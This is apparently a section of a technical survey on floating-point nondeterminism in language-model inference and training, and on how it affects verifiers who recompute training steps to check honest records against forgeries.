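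Token flips are rare at any single position. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that a change of batch size altered 0.3 to 1.3% of tokens, counting only positions where the preceding text was still identical. *LLM-42* attributes most of the difference between whole texts to the tokens after the first changed one. If every token had an independent 0.3% chance of flipping, two runs would still agree after 100 tokens in 74% of cases and after 1,000 tokens in 5%. At 1.3%, they would agree after 100 tokens in 27% of cases and almost never after 1,000.

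### Twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues ran four language models in vLLM with greedy decoding. They used two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32), for a total of 12 configurations. Two of the models, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They could generate up to 32,768 tokens. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could generate up to 2,048. The tasks were 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 500 from the MATH500 collection, and three sets of programming problems.

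The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied the most in accuracy:

| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME: problems with differing texts | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME: mean position of the first difference | 46 | 430 | none |
| AIME: standard deviation of accuracy, in points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| AIME: standard deviation of length, in tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| MATH500: problems with differing texts | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
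| MATH500: mean position of the first difference | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |
| MATH500: standard deviation of accuracy, in points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| MATH500: standard deviation of length, in tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |

Yuan and colleagues summarise these results as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. Both figures are standard deviations across the configurations, so the largest differences between configurations exceed them. On the six A100 configurations alone, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in BF16 (36.7% to 53.3%). In FP32, it solved 13 on all six.

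The large swing in accuracy is largely due to the small number of problems. On MATH500, nearly every text differed in BF16, yet the standard deviation of accuracy was only about one point, because gains and losses mostly cancel over 500 problems. They also cancel over repeated attempts. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and averaged the scores, the standard deviation between configurations fell below one point for all four models. Changing the configuration therefore mostly changes which problems a single run solves and has little effect on the model's average accuracy.

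The number format had a much clearer effect. FP16 has three more significant binary digits than BF16, so its rounding steps are eight times smaller. On MATH500, the probability of the top token varied about seven times less between configurations in FP16 than in BF16. On AIME, the first difference came about nine times later in FP16. This is roughly what one would expect if the number of positions where two tokens are close enough to swap is proportional to the discrepancy.

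FP32 removed most differences, but the reasoning models still produced differing texts for 24 to 30% of the hardest programming problems. For the model in the table, the share of MATH500 problems with differing texts is 2.2% in the paper's main text but 5.8% in its detailed results. FP32 also doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing texts below 3.4%.

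### Which of the three settings matters most

Yuan and colleagues report more variation with four GPUs than with two, with small batches than with large ones, and on the A100 than on the L40S. The trend for GPU count holds on the L40S but often reverses on the A100. These comparisons also do not measure what a verifier would want to know. For example, the figure for "two GPUs" is the spread between three batch sizes, all on two GPUs, so it does not measure how far results on two GPUs lie from results on four.

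The next table arranges the same figures by the settings that vary. It gives the standard deviation of the top token's probability, in percentage points, for the same DeepSeek model in BF16, using only positions before the texts diverge.

| Settings that vary | Configurations per group | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 3 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| GPU type and GPU count | 4 | 0.34 to 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.42 |
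| GPU count and batch size | 6 | 0.36 to 0.39 | 0.38 to 0.42 |

Changing the batch size alone produces about 90% as much spread on MATH500 as changing both the GPU type and the GPU count, and about 75% as much on AIME. Part of the gap arises because a standard deviation tends to be lower when computed from three values than from four. None of the three settings clearly has the largest effect, so these results don't support ranking batch size far below GPU type. They fit the idea that almost any change in the order of addition replaces the rounding errors with new ones of similar size.

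The experiment could have separated the effects of the three settings better than the published analysis does. The 12 configurations form 66 pairs, of which six differ only in GPU type, six only in GPU count and twelve only in batch size. Comparing the probabilities within these 24 pairs, up to the point where the texts first differ, would measure each setting's effect directly.

Yuan and colleagues also have no baseline for variation within a configuration, because they compare one greedy run from each. A server's actual batch changes as requests arrive and finish, so two runs with the same nominal batch size may differ. Cooper and colleagues control for this in their comparison of the A100, L40S and H100 by repeating greedy runs on each GPU with different random seeds. Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so any difference between these repetitions comes from batching and scheduling. Cooper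 and colleagues can therefore report it separately from the difference between GPUs.

### One prompt, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines isolated the effect of batching by switching it off. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time with greedy decoding. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

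All the texts agreed for the first 102 tokens, which include Feynman's date of birth. From the 103rd token, 992 runs gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". A test of only ten runs would probably miss a difference this rare, because if the runs were independent, all ten would produce "Queens" 92% of the time.

The company then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The only intended change was to make each request's arithmetic independent of the batch, so this is strong evidence that batching caused the 80 versions. However, the experiment used only one prompt, so the count of 80 does not generalize. A shorter answer or a prompt with fewer near-ties would have given fewer versions.

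The new kernels changed three operations:

- In normalisation, one processor adds up each row by itself, even when a small batch leaves other processors idle.
- Matrix multiplication uses the same tile sizes and tensor-core instruction for every batch size, and never uses split-K.
- Attention divides the earlier tokens into blocks of a fixed size. With 1,000 earlier tokens, a standard kernel that needs four parallel parts makes four blocks of 250, and under another load it may make a different number. The batch-invariant kernel always makes three blocks of 256 and one of 232.

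These restrictions slow inference. Thinking Machines measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 requests of about 100 output tokens each. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. Later software has narrowed the gap for some workloads. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the engine SGLang, with most cases between 25 and 45%. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput loss of up to 52% for Llama 3 models on H100s. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* now lists the feature as an option for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware.

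Different GPUs can generate different text even when the server is batch-invariant. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, using the same batch-invariant server and identical requests. The two GPUs share an architecture, but the tokens differed in about 58% of the calls in the main experiments. The accuracy of each setup changed by at most one percentage point, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed nearly all of these differences.

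### Tensor parallelism

Zhang and colleagues similarly separated the effects of tensor parallelism and batch size by removing one at a time. They ran each problem with tensor-parallel sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, each at batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, for a total of 12 configurations. They kept the GPU type the same within each comparison and sampled tokens with fixed random seeds instead of decoding greedily. On AIME, Qwen3-8B produced 12 distinct texts per problem with standard kernels, an average of 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels, and one when the kernels also fixed the order of addition across GPUs.

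The middle figure is eight because, with batch-invariant kernels, one and two GPUs each produced a single text at every batch size, while four and eight GPUs each produced three texts that varied with batch size. The all-reduce, which combines the GPUs' partial sums, is the likely cause. With two GPUs, it adds two numbers, and their order doesn't affect the result. With four, it can group the additions in several ways, and the choice may depend on how much data the GPUs exchange.

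The last step makes every configuration follow the same tree of additions. To add four blocks a, b, c and d, a single GPU computes (a + b) + (c + d). With two GPUs, one computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the all-reduce adds the results. Together with batch invariance, this made generation with Qwen3-8B on four H20 GPUs 22 to 63% slower.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the probabilities of the five most likely tokens moved. For Qwen3-8B on AIME, the largest difference between configurations averaged 1.00 percentage points with standard kernels and 0.91 with batch-invariant ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose slightly, from 2.65 to 2.75. Removing most of the batch effect cut the number of distinct texts by a third for Qwen3-8B but barely changed the spread in probabilities. A verifier who fixes the batch size but accepts any tensor-parallel size should therefore expect little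 reduction in the spread among honest re-runs.

A study of medical models has much larger samples but does not isolate the effect of parallelism. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary, non-distributed run with a run on two GPUs under the DeepSpeed framework. The language model HuatuoGPT2-7B gave different outputs for 25.5% of 48,622 exam questions and for 45.8% of 16,407 questions in another collection. DeepSpeed can use its own kernels, so the change of framework may explain much of this difference. Wang and colleagues also tested vision models on two and four GPUs, but they used images they had altered to provoke disagreement, so those rates do not describe ordinary inputs.

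### Token probabilities

Token probabilities give more information than the text generated from them. Fu and colleagues ran ten questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, on the A100, A6000, H200 and Ascend 910 while changing the other requests in the batch. At every position before the texts diverged, they recorded the standard deviation and range of the ten highest token probabilities.

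Most probabilities hardly moved. About 90% of them varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations occurred at probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. The way a model turns logits into probabilities explains this range. With two possible tokens whose logits differ by d, the first has the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A small change δ in d changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

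Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found less variation with larger batches. The results don't conflict, because Fu and colleagues replaced the other requests in the batch on one chip, while Yuan and colleagues compared different GPU types and counts at the same batch size.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive a text is, since the run's probabilities show where several tokens are similarly likely. This would avoid many repeated runs, but it requires a separate estimate of how much the logits vary, and their estimate leaves out differences between chips.

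The probability figures of Yuan and colleagues can't show whether one model's logits vary more than another's, because the factor p(1 − p) also affects the probabilities. Comparing the gaps between logits avoids this problem.

### Why text is a poor measure of numerical spread

Du and colleagues tested whether texts split because their numerical errors are larger. They ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in BF16 and FP16 on one GPU. The two formats produced different texts for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. The error inside the model was about as large for the problems whose texts agreed as for those whose texts split. The two groups differed instead in how far the top token's logit led the second-highest. In 30 of the 59 cases, the two highest BF16 logits were exactly tied where the texts split, whereas the median gap was 5.9 at comparable positions in the texts that agreed.

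The type of question affects how often the texts differ, even when the same two methods are compared. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compares ordinary decoding with a faster method in which the model checks four proposed tokens in one pass, which changes the matrix shapes. In outputs of up to 128 tokens, the texts differed for 41% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 81% and 74% of questions from two science sets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. The top two logits were within 0.25 of each other at 5.6% of positions in the mathematics texts and at 10 to 11% in the science texts. A verifier who used the share of differing texts to measure honest variation would get nearly twice the value with science questions as with mathematics problems.

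Models can also rank differently by how often their text differs between runs and by how much their probabilities vary. In Yuan and colleagues' BF16 runs on AIME, Llama-3.1-8B produced differing texts for only 53% of the problems, while the other three models did so for all of them. But its top-token probabilities varied more than those of the other models on both the A100 and the L40S. Shorter answers or fewer near-ties between tokens could explain why its text differed less often.

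Identical texts are weak evidence of identical numbers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one prompt that Qwen3-8B answered alone and in four kinds of batch. The text diverged from the solo run at the 58th token in a batch of eight, but matched it in batches of 32 and 128. Those larger batches may have changed the logits just as much without reversing the order of two tokens with nearly equal logits.

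Comparing only final answers or accuracy misses even more differences. Du and colleagues found that, out of 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. Its accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, although the outcome differed on 19 problems.

Text can still be useful for comparisons if the model, prompts and maximum length stay the same. The position of the first difference then roughly indicates the size of the discrepancy, as the change from BF16 to FP16 showed. To set an acceptance threshold, however, a verifier needs logits or activations measured on identical preceding text. Teacher forcing provides these at every position, while free generation provides them only up to the first differing token. In Yuan and colleagues' BF16 experiments, that token came after 22 to 104 tokens on average.

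## Experiments that repeat single training steps

Small differences between training runs can grow over many steps, as they can in free text generation, because each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Repeating single steps avoids this, much as teacher forcing does for text. The experimenter loads a recorded checkpoint, trains for one step on the recorded batch and measures the reproduction error. The next repetition starts from the next recorded checkpoint, not from the recomputed weights, so an error in one step can't affect the next.

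A training step involves more arithmetic than inference. The backward pass computes the gradient, which describes how the network's error changes with each weight, and the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights.

### Four small networks

Suliman and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of this kind on small networks. They wanted to know whether a prover could falsify the training data in a record and pass off the resulting error as rounding noise, so they first measured the noise. They used TensorFlow 2.15.0, CUDA 12.2 and cuDNN 8.9 throughout, with a learning rate of 0.01. They recomputed each recorded step ten times and reported the largest distance.

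In FP32, the largest reproduction error for any of the four networks was about 10⁻⁶, for a small transformer with a batch size of 50. Suliman and colleagues tried batch sizes of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, and each network's error varied by at most a factor of ten. They also trained in mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format. The errors were then much larger:

| Network and data | Weights | Largest error, FP16 | Largest error, BF16 |
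|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, census records | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | not given |
| VGGmini, small photographs | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

LeNet's error in FP32 was about 10⁻⁸ at a batch size of 100. From FP16 to BF16, the error grew by a factor of 7.4 for LeNet and 8.1 for VGGmini, which fits the fact that BF16's rounding steps are eight times as large. The fully connected network's error grew by a factor of 29, but its BF16 error also varied a great deal between recomputations.

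Suliman and colleagues found no correlation between error and model size in FP32, but they compared only four networks, which also differed in architecture and data, so a correlation could still exist. In their batch-size tests, prover and verifier always used the same number of examples per training step, because that number is part of the specified computation. The tests don't show what happens when the two sides divide the same batch differently among GPUs.

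### Turning autotuning off

Suliman and colleagues then recorded LeNet training on an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100 and recomputed each record on both GPUs. They give the largest errors as powers of ten:

| Setting | Same GPU | Other GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Autotuning on, batch size 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Autotuning on, batch size 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Autotuning off, batch size 100 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Turning autotuning off made recomputation on the same GPU exact, but it also made the error between the two GPUs about ten times larger.

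A likely reason is that each GPU then used a fixed set of kernels, and these sets differed more than the kernels autotuning had selected. The TF32 format may also have contributed, since the RTX 4090 supports it and the V100 does not. Suliman and colleagues did not trace the kernels, and point out that NVIDIA's closed source code makes the cause hard to establish. They measured the increase on one small network and one pair of GPUs, so it may not be typical.

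The TensorFlow option that Suliman and colleagues cite for turning autotuning off also makes the framework avoid other nondeterministic operations, such as atomic additions. The zero error on the same GPU therefore doesn't show whether autotuning or these other operations caused the earlier error of 10⁻⁸.

### An honest record that fails the check

Suliman and colleagues use these figures to show how a verifier could reject an honest prover. The verifier repeats LeNet's training steps on its own RTX 4090, finds errors of about 10⁻⁸ and uses that value as its acceptance threshold. The prover trained honestly on a V100. When the verifier recomputes the prover's steps, the error can reach 10⁻⁶, 100 times the threshold, and the verifier rejects the record.

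The 10⁻⁸ in the example comes from runs with autotuning and the 10⁻⁶ from runs without it, but the conclusion holds in both settings. With autotuning, the verifier would set a threshold of 10⁻⁸ and find an error of 10⁻⁷. Without it, the verifier would see no error on its own GPU, set the threshold at zero and find an error of 10⁻⁶. More repetitions on the RTX 4090 would not have helped, because they contain no information about the V100.

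The verifier could raise the threshold to 10⁻⁶, but this would also let larger errors from a dishonest prover pass. Suliman and colleagues tested attacks that replace examples in a recorded batch with others that produce a similar gradient. When the attack replaced the whole batch, its error was at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error in FP32 and FP16, and about 100 times in BF16. With a threshold 100 times too high, the verifier would still catch the FP32 and FP16 attacks.

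Replacing a single example is harder to detect. In FP32 and FP16, the error from this attack ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the reproduction error, depending on the example and the stage of training. In BF16, with one of 100 examples replaced, the error was sometimes no larger than the reproduction error. A verifier who raises the threshold to allow for an unknown GPU would therefore accept some of these forgeries.

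### Why the numbers don't carry over to other models

Suliman and colleagues used plain gradient descent, in which the new weights are

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − ηg,

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. The verifier starts from the same θᵢ but computes a slightly different gradient g′. Ignoring the rounding of the new weights, the reproduction error is

‖θᵢ₊₁ − θ′ᵢ₊₁‖ = η‖g − g′‖.

With a learning rate of η = 0.01, a difference of 10⁻⁵ between the gradients gives an error of 10⁻⁷ in the weights. At η = 0.001, the same difference gives an error of only 10⁻⁸. A threshold taken from one training run could therefore be ten times too loose for another that differs only in its learning rate.

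The distance also grows with the square root of the number of weights if the typical error per weight stays the same. A model with 8 billion weights has about 130,000 times as many as LeNet, so the distance would be about 360 times as large.

Very small errors also depend on FP32's rounding step, the gap between neighbouring numbers, which is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ for values between 1/32 and 1/16. If seven of LeNet's weights in this range differ by one rounding step each and the rest agree, the distance between the two sets of weights is √7 × 3.7 × 10⁻⁹, or about 10⁻⁸. The error that Suliman and colleagues measured on the same GPU may therefore come from only a few of LeNet's 61,706 weights. At this scale, a lower learning rate would make fewer weights differ, but each difference would still be at least one rounding step.

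The formula also fails for Adam, the usual kind of optimizer for large language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step, nearly every weight therefore moves by about one learning rate, however small its gradient is. If one GPU computes a gradient of 10⁻⁷ for some weight and another computes −10⁻⁷, the two copies of the weight end up almost two learning rates apart.

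*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of weights for a related reason. Clipping and scaling during the update can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. In tests of language, vision and diffusion models on ten GPUs, honest gradient differences were typically larger early in training than later. A threshold that suits the later steps may therefore be too strict for the first ones, even within one training run.

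*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system in which a GPU trains a model and a trusted CPU recomputes some of the steps. The training method protects privacy by limiting the length of each example's gradient, which can turn a rounding difference in that length into a visible change. The paper reports that most steps have a similar discrepancy, but a few have a much larger one. A threshold near the typical discrepancy rejects honest runs at those few steps, while a threshold high enough to accept them lets a dishonest GPU deviate by the same amount at every step.

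### Whether to accept any error at all

Some researchers reject all nonzero thresholds. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which no other set of training examples could have produced a recorded checkpoint. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. In a talk summary, Baluta mentions copyright lawsuits as an application, where a court would need to establish beyond reasonable doubt which data a company used.

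Such a proof rules out forgeries that reproduce the checkpoint exactly, but not those that only approximate it. It therefore works best when the verifier accepts no error. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues argue that a verifier with the original random seeds, software and hardware should get exactly the same weights, so any error suggests cheating.

Suliman and colleagues agree that zero error is possible under these conditions and may be necessary in high-stakes cases such as medical models, but they object that a verifier often lacks the original hardware. In their measurements, the RTX 4090 and the V100 disagreed even with autotuning off. Even on the same GPU with the same software, LeNet's error was about 10⁻⁸ with autotuning on, so a verifier who accepted no error would accuse an honest prover who had left it on.

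A zero threshold is therefore fair only if the prover knows about it before training and uses deterministic settings. Several 2026 projects show that this can work. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) trained language models with fixed random seeds and got exactly the same weights each time, except when it deliberately introduced a hardware fault.

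*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the dependence on hardware by using a library whose operations return the same bits on ordinary CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. They published a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) for every training step, so anyone can repeat a step and check for exact equality. This solves the problem for provers who adopt such a library, but it doesn't help with models already trained on ordinary kernels.

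Even an exact match may not fully identify the training data. Suliman and colleagues proved that, for certain fully connected networks, infinitely many batches have exactly the same gradient if the inputs can be any real numbers. They constructed one such batch by altering 32 images of digits, and it matched the gradient with an error of about 10⁻⁷. A zero threshold would reject this batch, but a threshold wide enough for both the RTX 4090 and the V100 might accept it. Their method doesn't guarantee valid pixel values, however, and they know of no efficient way to find a forged batch that has them.

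### Three GPU types and a log of roundings

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, looked for a way to make training give exactly the same results on different GPUs. They trained ResNet-50 (an image classifier with 23 million weights) and fine-tuned GPT-2 (a language model with 117 million) on an A40, a Titan Xp and an RTX 2080 Ti. Repeated runs on one GPU type produced identical weights, but different types produced different weights, even with the same PyTorch version, random seed and deterministic settings.

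Srivastava and colleagues compared pairs of trained models. Models trained on different GPU types were 1.1 apart in L2 distance on average, while models that received the training data in a different order were 133.2 apart. These distances include errors that grew over many steps, so they aren't comparable to Suliman and colleagues' single-step errors.

The method provides some information about single training steps. The prover computes each layer in 64-bit floating point (FP64) and rounds the result to 32-bit (FP32). Two GPUs usually round to the same number because their FP64 results are almost equal. Occasionally the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and rounding turns the small difference into the full gap between two adjacent FP32 numbers.

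The prover therefore records which way it rounded, and the verifier copies that choice when its own result is close to the boundary. Srivastava and colleagues found that the verifier made about 15 such corrections per step in the forward pass of ResNet-50 and 10 in the backward pass. For GPT-2, it made about 2 in the forward pass and 19 in the backward pass. The networks compute many millions of values in each step, so very few needed correction. When both sides rounded more coarsely, by also dropping the last five binary digits of FP32, the verifier made no corrections.

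The few corrections were still necessary, because the models otherwise diverged over the course of training, even though both sides rounded after every layer. With the corrections, the weights agreed exactly for every pair of GPUs. Achieving this agreement in the prototype made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower for the prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times slower for the verifier, and the compressed log took about 20 MB per step for GPT-2.

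Srivastava and colleagues also found that GPUs can generate different random numbers from the same seed, a difference unrelated to rounding. This affects GPT-2's training because it uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. With the same seed, PyTorch generated the same random numbers on all the GPU types they tested only up to a length of 40,960. For longer lists, an older GPU produced different numbers, and from a length of 69,633 the RTX 2080 Ti did as well. If two GPUs drop different values, they perform different computations, and their gradients can differ far more than rounding would explain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports the same problem after moves between hardware generations, which is why the initial weights for its numerical checks are generated on CPUs.

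### Parallelism layouts

In training, unlike in inference, data parallelism splits a sum, because the update uses the gradient of the whole batch. If the batch has 32 examples, a single GPU can add up all their contributions, while four GPUs each add up eight and the all-reduce combines the four totals. Pipeline parallelism has a similar effect if it divides the batch into smaller pieces, called micro-batches, and adds their gradients one after another. The number of micro-batches then determines how the terms are grouped.

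*CertiSum* (2026), which presents a method for bit-identical training across layouts, lists further influences. Context parallelism, which divides a long text among GPUs, splits the sums in attention during both the forward and the backward pass. The order in which the communication library combines the GPUs' partial sums also depends on the amount of data, the number of GPUs and the connections between them, so two runs with the same degree of parallelism can still add in a different order if their GPUs are connected differently.

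*EasyScale* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) showed that software can remove the differences due to data parallelism. The system divides the work among a fixed number of logical workers, however many GPUs are available. With four workers and two GPUs, each GPU runs two workers in turn, and the system adds the gradients as if there were four GPUs.

This alone didn't make the results identical. PyTorch collects gradients into groups before sending them to other GPUs, and it can group them differently after a restart. This changes the order of addition, so Li and colleagues saved the grouping with each checkpoint. To get identical results on different GPU types, they also had to fix the choice of kernels and limit the number of processors that some kernels use.

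The experiment covered eight models, each trained in three stages of 100 batches, first on four V100s, then two, and finally one V100 and two P100s. With all these measures, training gave the same bits as ordinary training on four V100s. This shows which differences a verifier can eliminate, but not how large they would otherwise be.

In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured the size of such differences to find programming errors. They ran one training step on a single GPU and the same step with tensor parallelism on a machine with eight L40S GPUs, then compared the activations and gradients using relative L2 distance. For a 128-layer model in BF16, the correct parallel version differed from the single-GPU version by roughly BF16's relative rounding error (0.4% or 0.8%, depending on the definition). Programming errors caused differences about 100 times larger.

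This leaves a wide gap where a verifier could set a threshold, but a dishonest prover can choose a deviation much smaller than a typical programming error. The method's mathematical analysis also assumes newly initialised weights, so the differences may be larger later in training.

Jiang and colleagues estimated the expected rounding differences without a second GPU. They ran the single-GPU program twice, changing the input by about one rounding error the second time, and measured how far the change spread through the network. The estimate had the same order of magnitude as the actual difference between the single-GPU and tensor-parallel runs.

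Their results also show why a verifier should compare gradients and not only the loss, a single number measuring the model's error on a batch. One programming error took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of training, to change the loss by 3%. Comparing the activations and gradients revealed it after one step, in 54 seconds. The same method found three previously unknown errors in widely used training software. A large discrepancy can therefore come from an honest prover whose software has a bug.

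Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 25 to 117 million weights under nine combinations of data parallelism and expert parallelism, which places different sub-networks (experts) on different processors. In FP32 on CPUs, the gradients from every combination agreed with those of a single process to within a relative error of 10⁻⁴. Two runs with the same combination agreed exactly.

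The model assigns each token to the experts with the highest scores, so a rounding difference can change the assignment when two scores are almost equal. A different expert then processes the token, and the gradients of both experts change by much more than the rounding difference. After 16 steps, changing the layout had altered 0.06 to 0.10% of the assignments, almost all of them near-ties. Near-ties made up 2.7% of assignments in models with 8 experts and 23.3% in models with 64, so rounding may change more assignments in recent models with many small experts.

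Some layout changes also alter the specified computation. Training software often limits how many tokens an expert may accept and applies this limit separately on each machine. If the same batch runs on a different number of machines, the experts may reject different tokens. Xin found that, after eight steps, such per-machine rules caused a difference in the models' predictions about 400 times larger than a change in the order of addition did. The specification therefore has to state how the rules group the tokens, or a verifier might treat this difference as rounding noise.

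Few single-step measurements have been published for large models. *AutoParallel* (2026) compares two layouts for Llama 3 8B on 32 GPUs, but reports the difference in loss over a 1,000-step run. The developers of Beam compare the loss at each step when they move to another cluster and test whether the differences average zero. That test can detect a consistent bias, but it can miss large differences in opposite directions that cancel out.

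None of these studies reports separate single-step distances for tensor, pipeline and data parallelism on the same large model. Jiang and colleagues' method could measure them for models small enough to run on a single GPU. For larger models, Jiang and colleagues suggest either moving part of the reference computation to CPU memory, which is slow, or running the reference with only those forms of parallelism that earlier tests have shown to be correct.

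## Experiments that repeat long stretches of training

When a verifier repeats many training steps in a row, the errors of earlier steps can shrink or grow. Suppose two runs of plain gradient descent differ by a small amount d in one weight. If the slope of the loss changes at a rate h as that weight changes, the two gradients differ by about hd. After a step with learning rate η, the difference between the weights is

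d′ ≈ (1 − ηh)d + r,

where r is the new rounding difference from that step. With η = 0.1 and h = 1, the old difference shrinks by 10% per step. With h = −1, which occurs where the loss curves downwards, it grows by 10% per step, and 100 such steps multiply it by almost 14,000. A network with millions of weights usually has directions of both kinds, and the growing differences soon outweigh the others.

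Verifiers therefore check short segments. Longer segments save storage, because the prover keeps fewer checkpoints, but they give honest errors more time to grow.

### One step and 78,000 steps

Jia and colleagues measured this growth in 2021 on two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each run took 200 epochs (passes through the data) of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in total. They repeated the training with the same initial weights and batches.

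They divided the reproduction error by a reference distance, which is the distance between two models with the same architecture and data but different initial weights and batches. A value near 1 means that the repetition ended about as far from the original as an unrelated model would. For ResNet-20, the largest normalised errors in L2 distance were:

| Steps repeated in a row | Operations | Normalised error |
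|---|---|---|
| 1 | standard | 0.001 |
| 78,000 | standard | 0.955 |
| 78,000 | deterministic | 0.569 |

The value for one step looks negligible partly because it is divided by a large reference distance. For ResNet-20 that distance was 71.4, so a value of 0.001 corresponds to an absolute error of about 0.07. This is tens of thousands of times the largest FP32 error Suliman and colleagues found on their small networks, but the networks and training settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

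PyTorch has settings that replace some nondeterministic kernels with deterministic ones. These settings reduced the full-run error for ResNet-20 but not for ResNet-50, slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Jia and colleagues suspect that the main source of randomness in ResNet-50 was outside the operations these settings covered. Srivastava and colleagues later got identical weights from repeated ResNet-50 training on one GPU type, so the remaining error was not inherent to the network.

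With one checkpoint per epoch, the error stayed well below that of a full run. For ResNet-20, it was also lower than that of the full run with deterministic operations. Many people save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, so Jia and colleagues concluded that a prover needs no extra storage.

They also varied the learning rate, using segments of 12 steps, and found a clear effect only at a rate of 1, where training may become unstable. This seems to conflict with the formula for plain gradient descent, in which the error of a single step grows in proportion to the learning rate. The normalisation may explain the discrepancy, since a tenfold change in an error far below 1 is hard to see on this scale.

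Jia and colleagues allow any acceptance threshold between the largest reproduction error and the reference distance. This range is wide, and a threshold near the top would reject only weights unrelated to the prover's run. They also suggest using the average size of a few training updates as the threshold. If each segment is one step long, skipping a step produces an error equal to the size of the missing update, so this threshold would accept any skipped step whose update is smaller than that average. Their verifier reduces this problem by checking the largest updates in each epoch.

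An honest prover has to pass every check. If the verifier checks one segment in each of 200 epochs, and each honest segment has an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the verifier will reject 18% of honest provers.

### Whether the growth needs fresh noise

Jia and colleagues explain the large full-run error with an argument about entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. They write a training step as

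Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η∇L(Wₜ) + zₜ,

where zₜ is noise from the hardware and low-level software. They assume that the noise is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution. Each step then adds the same amount of entropy H(z), so a run of T steps has

H(W₀, …, W_T) = H(W₀) + T·H(z).

For example, if each step had two equally likely results, ten steps would add ten bits and allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. Jia and colleagues conclude that the number of possible histories grows exponentially and that a long run is therefore hard to repeat exactly.

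The formula follows from its assumptions, but they often fail. In a deterministic configuration, H(z) is zero. If a verifier doesn't know which of 192 equally likely such configurations the prover used, the uncertainty is log₂ 192, or about 7.6 bits, whether the run lasts ten steps or 78,000. Steps also aren't independent if autotuning selects kernels at the start and keeps them, because that choice affects every step. The distribution of the noise can also change during a run. Su and colleagues found larger gradient differences early in training.

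Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the histories end. All 1,024 in the example could end within 10⁻⁶ of each other or far apart, depending on how training amplifies small differences.

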